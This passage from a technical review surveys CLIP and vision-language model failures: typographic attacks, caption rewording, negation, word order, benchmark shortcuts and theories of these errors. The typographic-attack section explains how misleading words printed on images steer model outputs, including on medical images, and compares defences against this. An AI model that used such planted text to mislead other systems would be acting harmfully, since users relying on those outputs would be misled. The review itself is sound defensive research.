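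They first trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the written word from the class token after each layer. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy on the word was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99%. To find the heads responsible, they added writing to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head $h$ a score:

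$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in W}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention from the class token to patch $t$ of image $x$, and $W$ is the set of patches with writing, which filled the bottom two rows. In an image with 14 rows of patches, a head that attended equally to every patch would add 2/14, or about 0.14, to its score. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

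The method tries disabling heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and keeps a head disabled if that improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In the smallest model, it disabled 8 of 144 heads. Hufe and colleagues also confirmed that these heads cause the problem. When they made the heads attend less to the patches, misleading words had less effect.

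The table shows results for five OpenCLIP encoders. The first three numeric columns give accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, with a wrong category name typed on each photograph. The last two come from a reading test in which CLIP matched pictures of words to a short list.

| Encoder | No defence | Heads disabled | Text blurred | Reading, no defence | Reading, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
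| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Disabling the heads adds 17 to 22 points under attack and loses less than one point on the same photographs without writing. It also makes the model considerably worse at reading, so it suits only applications that don't need text. A simpler defence, which used existing software to find any text in the picture and blurred it before CLIP processed the image, worked better for all five encoders. Blurring also makes the text unreadable, and the software has to run on every image, whereas disabling heads adds no work after the initial search.

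Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading labels typed on the images lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Disabling some of the model's attention heads raised it back to 81.4%.

### Results from 2026

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found a faster way to choose the heads. For each head, they draw random directions in its output and use gradients to measure how strongly the patches with writing contribute to each direction. This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and needs no object labels. Across four test sets and five encoders, accuracy averaged 75.5%, compared with 69.4% for Dyslexify when both methods used the same small set of images. The method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic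 Circuits* (2026) also suppresses the parts of CLIP that carry text. It uses images where words appear as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other things that could belong in the scene.

These defences do little for recent vision-language models. Liu and colleagues tested seven on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text, from a benchmark called RIO-Bench:

| Model | No defence | Heads disabled |
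|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.2% | 49.8% |

Some of these questions would be difficult without the text, so the writing does not explain every error. But no model gained as much as two points. Unlike CLIP, these models pass the output for every patch to the language model, so text can affect the answer in many more ways. Hufe and colleagues had warned that this might limit their method. The larger model also did worse in two of the comparisons (Qwen3-VL 30B against 8B, and InternVL3.5 14B against 8B), so the advantage of larger language models in SCAM does not always hold.

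Words in an image can affect a model through their meaning as well as their appearance. *Textural or Textual* (2025) compares synonyms with words that look alike but differ in meaning, and finds that spelling and meaning compete in a model's early layers. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, edited the writing in 600 attacked images and tested two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the original attack text and 88.9% on the clean images. Changing the text's appearance, such as its font or contrast, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. Of the five edits that targeted meaning, two hid the text completely and three replaced it with a neutral word, meaningless characters or a corrupted spelling. For these two models, the attack depends mainly on the text's meaning.

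Lu and colleagues based a defence on this result. It finds text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with a different unrelated word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original image. If the question is about a price on a sign, for example, the model will probably give different answers for the two copies, so the defence keeps the answer based on the real price. The defence corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused, and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. It works on closed models too, but it requires several extra steps for every question.

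A good defence has to preserve the model's ability to read text, because people often want it to read signs and documents. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) introduced RIO-Bench, which pairs versions of the same scene, one where the model should use the text and one where it should ignore it. Recent models and existing defences did not do both well. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the image encoder a written instruction about what to look for. Standard models scored 48.31% on ImageNet photographs with a wrong category name across the middle, and instructing the new encoder to ignore text improved accuracy. This fits Shah's point that the right answer depends on what the user is asking.

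Most of the models in these 2026 tests are open and fairly small. The only closed model Lu and colleagues used was GPT-4.1-mini, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

### How foreseeable the failure was

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, foresaw typographic attacks. According to the credits in Goh and colleagues' article, he was the first to notice that CLIP was learning to read. After the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested typographic attacks as a research direction, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked. Fort called the effect "in retrospect predictable" two days after OpenAI published the finding. Predicting it required knowing only that CLIP used writing as evidence for a label and that its training did little to make it ignore misleading writing.

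CLIP's tendency to be misled by words written in an image would have been much harder to predict before the model could read. A developer who tested the ViT-B/32 trained on 128 million pairs would have found no such weakness, but the weakness grew as the models became more accurate on clean photographs. Good results from a small trial model therefore don't rule out this failure in a more accurate one.

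A model's reading ability does not determine how often text in an image misleads it. The largest LLaVA-1.6 model reads better than the smaller ones and is misled less often, but Westerhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study of vision-language models that found the opposite relationship. A developer who knows that a model can read has good reason to expect some errors caused by text in images, but has to test the model to find out how many.

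## Changes in the wording of captions and labels

Typographic attacks change the words inside an image, but CLIP's answer also depends on the words the user types. Researchers test this by keeping the image fixed, making a small change to the text, and measuring how much the similarity score changes. The score should hardly change if the new text means the same thing, and it should fall if the new text is false. A model has to pass both checks, because it could pass the first by ignoring the text, or the second by giving every edited caption a low score.

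### Rewording a search query

Tran and Rossetto applied the first check to video search in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025). They took 190 queries from TRECVID, a series of public search evaluations, and had seven CLIP-type models rank about a million video frames for each query. They then reworded the queries and had the models rank the frames again. Some rewordings were trivial, such as a typo, a capital letter or an extra full stop. Others cut the query down to its keywords or nouns, sometimes in shuffled order. The rest used synonyms or paraphrases.

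They compared each pair of rankings by rank-biased overlap, whose standard form is

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{k-1}\,\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the top $k$ frames in the two rankings. With their setting of $p=0.99$, the first hundred results carry about 85% of the weight. Instability is $1-\mathrm{RBO}$, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common. (The formula printed in the paper would give even identical rankings an instability of about 0.95, so it is presumably a misprint.)

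The baseline instability, estimated by regression, was 0.568. Using synonyms, paraphrasing a query and cutting it to keywords all changed the results a great deal. Shuffling the keywords had less effect than removing the other words. Trivial edits had smaller effects, but even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the ranking.

The instability figure probably overstates the harm to users, because a different ranking is not necessarily worse. Tran and Rossetto did not measure whether the new results were less relevant, and hundreds of frames in a million may fit a query equally well. Some change is also reasonable when a query is reduced to keywords, since "dog car" does not mean the same thing as "a dog behind a car". The effect of the full stop is harder to justify because it does not change the query's meaning.

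To find such overreactions, Tran and Rossetto divided instability by how far the rewording had moved the query's embedding:

$$B=\log\left(\text{instability}\times\frac{D}{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the original and reworded query, and $D$ is the average distance between two different queries. Suppose a full stop moves the embedding by 1% of $D$ and causes an instability of 0.2, while a paraphrase moves it by 30% of $D$ and causes an instability of 0.7. The paraphrase changes the ranking more, but the ratio of instability to $d/D$ is 20 for the full stop and only 2.3 for the paraphrase. In the actual results, trivial edits had the highest values of $B$.

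Three models were steadier than the rest. One uses the language model Llama 3 as its text encoder, another uses the text encoder that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained to resist character changes, and the third was trained on captions in many languages. The Llama-based model handled paraphrases best but consistently did badly on queries cut to keywords, a common way to search.

### True captions against false ones

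Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, ran both checks on 40,000 COCO photographs with five captions each. Most of the paraphrases added a phrase such as "in this image", and some used synonyms or changed the sentence structure. Lee made each false caption by replacing one word with another from a list of 11 objects, 11 colours or five numbers. The table shows how often the true caption scored higher than the false one, and how much paraphrasing changed the similarity on average.

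| Model | Object changed | Colour changed | Number changed | Shift under paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 95% | 83% | 66% | 0.008 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 96% | 89% | 76% | 0.010 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 95% | 87% | 75% | 0.005 |
| SigLIP base | 47% | 47% | 49% | 0.055 |
| SigLIP 2 base | 69% | 61% | 61% | 0.041 |

CLIP detects a wrong object in a caption far more reliably than a wrong number. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the true caption's similarity to the image was higher than the false caption's by an average of 0.037 when the object was wrong, 0.015 when the colour was wrong and only 0.004 when the number was wrong. Paraphrasing a caption without changing its meaning shifted the similarity by twice as much as a wrong number did. A false caption with favourable wording can therefore easily score higher than a true one if its only error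 is a number.

The SigLIP figures are hard to believe. Lee attributes them to SigLIP's loss, which does not rank texts against each other. But a model that can't tell whether a caption should mention a cat or a person would do badly at ordinary classification, and in the SCAM tests a SigLIP ViT-B/16 chose the right one of two labels for 99.2% of clean photographs.

The scoring rule cannot explain the discrepancy. Lee compared cosine similarities. SigLIP's own score multiplies the cosine by a positive constant, adds another constant and converts the result to a probability, but none of these steps changes which caption ranks first. The prompt format is not the cause either, because the true and false captions differ by a single word.

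A more likely cause is padding, the filler that brings texts to a standard length. SigLIP's text encoder was trained on texts padded to a fixed length and takes its embedding from the last position, so unpadded text can distort the embedding. Lee used each model's official preprocessing but does not specify the padding. Distorted embeddings would explain why adding a phrase changed SigLIP's similarities so much. They would also fit an example in which SigLIP gave a true caption about a cat a similarity of −0.079 and the false version, about a person, −0.007. This evidence is circumstantial, but the SigLIP scores should not count as evidence against its loss function until someone repeats the test with full padding.

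### "No" and "not"

Lee's false captions name something that is not in the picture, but a caption can also be false because it denies something that is there. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, which has 79,239 test items made from photographs, generated images, videos and chest X-rays. In one task, the model searches for an image using a description that also says something is absent. In the other, it chooses among four captions, so guessing would score 25%.

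Negation made image search moderately less accurate. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 put the right COCO image in its top five for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 48.0% of captions with a negated object, where chance is close to zero. Negation did much more harm when CLIP had to choose among four captions for an image. On one set of photographs, CLIP got 82% right when the correct caption only named things in the picture, but 3% when the correct caption only said that something was missing.

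Ignoring negation explains a score so far below chance. One of the photographs shows a motorbike and no people. The correct caption says that there is no person in the image, and a wrong one says that the image does not feature a motorbike. If the model ignores "no" and "not", it compares the picture with "person" and "motorbike" and picks the wrong caption because it recognises the motorbike. Anyone who knows that CLIP tends to ignore negation can predict its answer to such a question.

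CLIP's overall score is less certain. Alhamoud and colleagues give 39% for the COCO questions in their main results and 16% in an appendix. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports 39.4% for the same model. The difference may arise because NegBench has two versions of the questions, one built from fixed templates and one that a language model rephrased. If so, the rephrasing lowered CLIP's score from above chance to below it. Alhamoud and colleagues also found no benefit from larger models, although in the appendix the largest scores 32% and the smallest 24%.

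Captions rarely describe what is missing from a picture. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. In a dataset the size of OpenAI's, that could still be up to 2.8 million captions, so rarity may not fully explain CLIP's trouble with negation. The training task also does little to make CLIP learn from negations. If a caption reads "a beach with no people", the word "beach" is usually enough to find the right image in the batch.

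Ignoring negation could be dangerous in medicine. In *Study shows vision-language models can't handle queries with negation words*, Zewe describes a radiologist whose patient has swollen tissue but no enlarged heart. If the radiologist searches for similar cases and the model returns patients with both conditions, heart disease will look much more likely than it is.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical models on X-rays that showed lung opacity, an abnormally dense area. The models first chose between lung opacity and another condition, then between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tasks. Accuracy was 15.8% lower on the second task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH. CONCH was a poor choice for this test because its developers built it for pathology images, not X-rays. The experiment also covered only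 one condition, so it gives a reason to test medical systems on negation but does not show how often they would mislead a doctor.

### Word order

CLIP may also ignore how words fit together. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with over 50,000 cases. A bag of words is a list of a text's words without their order. In the relation test, a model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test swaps descriptions, so a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. The two order tests mix a correct caption with four scrambled versions of it. NegCLIP, in the last column, is a CLIP model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained further to reject altered captions.

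| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Order, Flickr captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP does better than chance on all four, so it does not behave exactly like a bag of words. But its scores are very low for such easy questions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to the training task. They shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search tests and found that most models lost little accuracy. A model can therefore match images to captions well without using word order. Contrastive training trains models on the same kind of matching, and a batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order.

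*Winoground* (2022) uses only true captions. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions with the same words in different orders. A model gets the caption score if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. It gets the group score if it does both. Random scores would pass each of the first two tests a quarter of the time. For the group score, the two correct pairings must have the two highest of the four similarities, which has a $2!\,2!/4!=1/6$ probability by chance. The table uses results from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025).

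| Model | Caption score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 31.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.3% | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |

The image scores are below chance, as we would expect if a model hardly distinguishes the two captions, because it would then pick the same image for both and get one wrong. SigLIP 2 does better than CLIP on all three scores, which is another reason to doubt Lee's figures.

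Winoground also tests other abilities, so a low score does not measure CLIP's grasp of word order alone. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) notes that some items use non-literal language or symbolic pictures, such as children's drawings. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text.

### Tests that a model can pass without the image

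Many other tests are too easy because people can reject the wrong caption, such as "the grass is eating the horse", without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (2023) compared 17 CLIP models with two text-only models, one that scores captions for common sense and one that scores them for grammar. The text-only models did best on 9 of 10 existing test tasks.

SugarCrepe introduced a test with more natural false captions and used text-only models to filter out items that gave the answer away. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) showed that the filtering had not solved the problem. They gave several language models only the captions and chose the caption to which each model assigned the higher probability.

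| Model | Sees the image | Detail added | Object replaced | Words swapped | Average of all seven parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | yes | 68.2% | 90.9% | 64.0% | 72.9% |
| LLaMA 13B | no | 93.6% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 70.9% |
| Caption model | no | 99.1% | 58.5% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Caption model, also trained on COCO | no | 99.3% | 71.6% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

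The "detail added" and "words swapped" columns refer to attributes such as colours. CLIP is clearly better than the text-only models when the false caption names the wrong object. When the caption contains an extra detail, the text-only models are almost perfect, partly because longer captions tend to be less probable. Filtering removed the clues that one model could use but left others in place. One of the models used for filtering scored only 52.7% on the finished test, but a related model that was not used for filtering scored 68.5%.

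This flaw casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. If a test has a shortcut and CLIP still gets only 63%, the shortcut can't explain its errors. But if a model improves after training on altered captions, it may only have learned to recognise the alterations. Winoground largely avoids this problem because each of its two captions matches a different image in the pair, so a model that ignores the images picks the same caption for both and scores zero.

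### Whether training on altered captions helps

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP with false captions made by swapping words and phrases, then tested it on captions with swapped or scrambled words. NegCLIP kept most of its accuracy on ordinary classification, and its score on COCO captions rose from 46% to 86%. Because the training and test captions were altered in similar ways, part of that gain may come from learning to give odd sentences lower scores.

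*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) tested models on edited captions that were still true. Models trained to reject false captions did worse when the test included these, and in almost all cases they were more likely than the original CLIP to reject a harmless edit. Models trained on swapped words were the most sensitive to harmless swaps. They had partly learned to treat any edited caption as wrong, which raises their scores on tests with false edits more than it improves their ability to tell true captions from false ones. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) tries to prevent this by giving the model four true captions for every false one.

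Training on negation has had similar results. Alhamoud and colleagues used a language model to add absent objects to the captions of CC12M, a collection of about 10 million image-text pairs. They also wrote multiple-choice questions with four options, like those in their test. The table shows how further training changed OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on COCO.

| Further training | Search, ordinary captions | Search, negated captions | Four-way questions (chance 25%) |
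|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original CC12M captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation, and questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Alhamoud and colleagues report a 10-point gain on negated searches, but training on the original captions, without negations, produced 6.5 points of it, so the negations added only 3.3. The negations clearly helped with the questions, where training on the original captions had lowered accuracy. Adding practice questions raised that accuracy further but made both kinds of search worse than training on captions alone.

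*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) separates two uses of negation. In CC-Neg, a model chooses between a true caption and one that falsely says an object in the picture is absent. In NegRefCOCOg, it chooses which of two images matches a caption that says something is absent. The earlier models CoN-CLIP and NegationCLIP were each trained for one of these tasks, and Xu trained Omni-NegCLIP for both.

| Model (ViT-B/32) | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
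|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.6% |

The near-perfect scores on CC-Neg are weak evidence that models understand negation. The caption with the added "no", "not" or "without" is always the false one, so a model could pass by rejecting negated captions without looking at the image. CoN-CLIP seems to have learned something close to this. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives all negated captions nearly the same embedding, whichever object they mention. When the negated caption is true, CoN-CLIP does slightly worse than the original CLIP. Omni-NegCLIP doesn't do worse than CLIP on those items, but it still gets more than a third of them wrong.

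CLIP's text encoder does not discard negation completely. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the encoder that process it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) likewise places the word-order problem in the comparison between image and text rather than in either embedding alone. Xiao and colleagues therefore left CLIP unchanged and corrected the comparison. For a text with a negation, their method estimates the embedding $t_{\text{neg}}$ of the thing denied and computes

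$$S=s(x,t)-\lambda\max\left(s(x,t_{\text{neg}}),0\right)$$

where $s$ is CLIP's scaled similarity between image $x$ and a text, and a small network sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For "a street with no dog", a picture loses points to the extent that it matches "dog".

Xiao and colleagues' method scored 96.6% on CC-Neg and 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions, which test the same skill. CoN-CLIP scored 99.7% on CC-Neg, the test it was trained for, but 25.7% on the COCO questions, which is chance level. CoN-CLIP also lost about three points on ImageNet, while the new method lost less than one. Xiao and colleagues do not give the original CLIP's score on the COCO questions. If it is 16%, their method is a large improvement, but if it is 39%, their method made CLIP worse.

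In *HANCLIP*, the newest of these studies, retraining raised a ViT-B/32's average recall on searches with negation from 54.4% to 60.4%. The highest score on the four-way COCO questions in any of these studies is 59.4%, from a version of CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues trained only on questions of the same form.

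## Theoretical explanations of the failures

Tests can show that CLIP relies on backgrounds or ignores negation, but not whether its training method makes these failures inevitable. Theorists study that question by proving how a simpler system must behave, so their conclusions apply to CLIP only as far as it resembles that system. Two of these studies use almost the same equations but reach opposite conclusions about backgrounds.

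### A model with one object and one background

Wang, Lin and colleagues, who made CounterAnimal, took their set-up from *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It describes each picture with two numbers, one for the object and one for the background. If the categories are cows ($y=1$) and camels ($y=-1$), the object's number is $z_{\text{obj}}=y$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, which represents how much animals of one kind vary. The background's number is $z_{\text{bg}}=\mu a$ plus a little noise, where $a$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and $\mu$ is the strength of the background signal. The animal has its usual background ($a=y$) in a share $p$ of the training pairs. Each caption contains the same two numbers as its picture.

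Both studies use linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss. The step that carries both proofs is a formula for the similarity that training produces between an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$:

$$s(z,z')\approx\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,z_i\,z'_j$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ in the training pairs. Any image feature that tends to accompany a text feature gets a weight, whether or not it is part of the object. The label "cow" names an animal and no background, so its features are $(1,0)$, and its similarity to an image is

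$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{obj}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{bg}}$$

The label "camel" gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the model answers "cow" when this number is positive.

If object and background agree in 95% of training pairs, $2p-1=0.9$. With $\sigma^2=1$, the score for "cow" is $2z_{\text{obj}}+0.9\mu z_{\text{bg}}$. A cow on sand has an average $z_{\text{obj}}$ of 1 and a $z_{\text{bg}}$ of about $-\mu$, so its average score is about $2-0.9\mu^2$. The table ignores the small noise in the background.

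| Background strength $\mu$ | Average "cow" score for a cow on sand | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| 1.5 | −0.03 | 97.8% | 49.5% |
| 2 | −1.60 | 99.7% | 21.2% |

The loss rewards some use of the background whenever the background and the object agree more than half the time. The background outweighs a typical object only when $\mu^2(2p-1)>1+\sigma^2$, where $p$ is the rate of agreement. With $\sigma=1$ and 95% agreement, $\mu$ must be above 1.49. Agreement above 75% is enough if $\mu$ is 2, but even perfect agreement is not enough if $\mu$ is 1.

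Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that when agreement is close to 100% and $\mu$ is at least $(\sigma^2+2)/2$, or 1.5 in this example, the model gets at least about half of the pictures with unusual backgrounds wrong, which is no better than guessing.

### When detailed captions help

Xue and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1, and the two theorems differ in this assumption. With $\sigma^2=1$ and agreement close to 100%, they prove that contrastive training gets at least about 69% of the pictures with unusual backgrounds right. A classifier trained on labels gets at most a third of them right. The classifier only has to separate cows from camels, and grass is a more consistent clue than the varied appearance of cows. The contrastive loss also requires the model to match each cow with its own caption instead of another cow's, so the model has to learn how cows differ, which is why $\sigma^2$ appears in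 the object's weight.

The advantage depends on the captions. If they only say "cow", the text no longer reflects the variation among cows, and the object's weight falls from 2 to 1 while the background's weight stays the same. In the 95% example with $\mu=1$, accuracy on unusual backgrounds falls from 70.9% to 54.0%. Captions that describe the background in more detail make almost no difference.

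The two theorems are therefore compatible. Wang, Lin and colleagues are right that contrastive training does not guarantee robustness to a strong misleading background, but their theorem does not compare CLIP with a classifier trained on labels. To make that comparison, they fine-tuned OpenAI models on ColoredCOCO, a dataset in which each of nine categories usually has its own background colour. Contrastive fine-tuning was no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning. But the captions followed the template "a photo of" plus the category name, sometimes with the background colour, and contained no information about how objects of one category differ. Xue and colleagues' theory also predicts no benefit from such captions, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

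Captions can help even when the background is a strong cue, if categories share features. Xue and colleagues give the example of trees, which usually have green leaves in pictures labelled "tree". A picture of a wolf may also show a bare tree. If the caption mentions the tree, the model can learn that trees need not be green, which a classifier given only the label "wolf" cannot learn from that picture.

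Suppose there are 1,000 categories, background signals are twice as strong as object signals, and features appear at a third of their usual strength in pictures of other categories. Xue and colleagues' formula then gives 100% accuracy if captions mention each incidental feature more than about 13% of the time, and at most 50% if they mention it less often. The jump is abrupt because this version of the model has no noise. A real network's accuracy would presumably change more gradually.

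Xue and colleagues found in an experiment that replacing real captions with bare labels made the model less robust. This is some evidence against Fang and colleagues' view that captions contribute little, but Xue and colleagues trained only a small network on top of existing encoders.

The theory predicts lower accuracy on pictures where a strong background contradicts the object. It fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the background causes a larger share of errors when the object is small. Typographic attacks would fit too, with the written word as the strong signal. But the theory doesn't explain why most of CLIP's errors on animals are confusions between similar species. Neither research group has measured $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for real animals, so we can't yet use the equations to predict that vultures will have a larger accuracy gap than beavers.

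### The gap between images and texts

Other theories are based on the geometry of the embeddings. Image embeddings occupy one region of the space and text embeddings another, even though training pulls matching images and texts together. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

The cause of the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings, is disputed. Liang and colleagues, who described the gap in 2022, proposed that it exists before training and that the contrastive loss preserves it. However, *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerges even when training starts without one. It points to an information imbalance, since a picture usually contains much more than its caption describes.

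Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that training can leave an existing gap open. They assume that the images and texts start as two tight clusters, far apart. The first training steps then flatten both clusters in the direction of the gap, until all images have the same coordinate in that direction and so do all texts. If $g$ is the gap and is at right angles to all other differences between embeddings, the squared distance between image $x$ and text $y$ becomes

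$$\lVert x-(y+g)\rVert^2=\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The gap adds the same amount to every distance, so it cancels when the loss compares one text with another. Training can reach almost zero loss without closing it. (The proof also assumes that images and texts match up nearly one to one from this point on, which Chowers and colleagues observed late in the training of a toy model.)

Chowers and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, a smaller gap makes the model's answers more stable when embeddings move slightly, without changing its accuracy on undisturbed inputs. The same distances show why. If a new wording moves a text's embedding by a small vector $e$, the squared distance to the image changes by $2e\cdot(y+g-x)+\lVert e\rVert^2$. The term $2e\cdot g$ does not depend on whether the text fits the image, and it grows with the gap. If the new wording moves two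 labels by different amounts along the gap, this term can change which label is closer to the image.

This theory predicts that CLIP will be sensitive to harmless changes in wording. In one of Chowers and colleagues' examples, CLIP recognises a dog when the labels begin "a photo of a" but chooses "frog" when they begin "photograph of the". Changing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Tran and Rossetto likewise suggest that the gap is one reason trivial edits change search results. The theory cannot be used to predict which rewording will change the answer for which picture, and it does not address negation.

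Closing the gap does not always help either. Chowers and colleagues found that a slightly larger gap improved zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's effects and remedies vary by task.

### Whether one shared space is enough

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no model that compares single vectors by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, can represent both the basic content of images and any one of attributes, spatial relations or negation, however well it is trained.

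Their basic condition is that a picture of two objects must be more similar to the name of each than to the name of anything absent. They look for the embedding that best satisfies this, by maximising its similarity to the two objects and minimising its similarity to all others. The answer is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length 1. Next, they argue that an attribute such as "red" adds roughly the same vector to any object. The embedding of a red car and a blue dog is then proportional to

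$$\text{car}+\text{dog}+\text{red}+\text{blue}$$

If an image's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of the concepts in it, a picture of a blue car and a red dog has the same embedding as a picture of a red car and a blue dog, so the model can't distinguish them. For negation, Kang and colleagues argue that the embedding of "not a dog" must be exactly opposite to that of "a dog". But "not a dog" and "not a cat" should be more similar than "a dog" and "a cat", because both negations are true of most things. Reversing both vectors leaves their similarity unchanged, so the embeddings can't meet both requirements.

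The first step is weak because the basic condition only requires present objects to score higher than absent ones, and many embeddings besides the sum satisfy it. Suppose present objects score at least 0.05 higher. An encoder could add a component of length 0.01 that depends on which colour belongs to which object. This would change each similarity by only about 0.01, so present objects would still score higher, but the two pictures would have different embeddings. Kang and colleagues show that their result holds under random noise, but that doesn't cover a component that records the pairing, because such a component isn't random.

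Lo (2026) confirms this objection with a proof in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. Lo restates the conditions for objects and attributes and shows that embeddings can meet them if the space has at least twice as many dimensions as the scene has objects. CLIP's smaller models have 512 dimensions, enough for 256 objects. Lo's conditions do not cover spatial relations or negation, so the proof leaves those parts of Kang and colleagues' argument untested.

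Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, show how an encoder can do it. Let red and cube be 1, and blue and sphere be −1. Adding the numbers gives 0 for both possible pairings. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives a different result for each:

| Scene | Sum of all four | Sum of the two products |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
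| Red sphere, blue cube | 0 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

An encoder could use some dimensions for sums, which record what is present, and others for products, which record what belongs together. Uselis and colleagues trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on artificial scenes and found this kind of structure in the ones that succeeded. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to recognise the rest reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, increasing the share used in training from 30% to 40% raised accuracy on unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. In the main experiments, both encoders took lists of symbols as input, so the task was much simpler than learning from photographs and captions.

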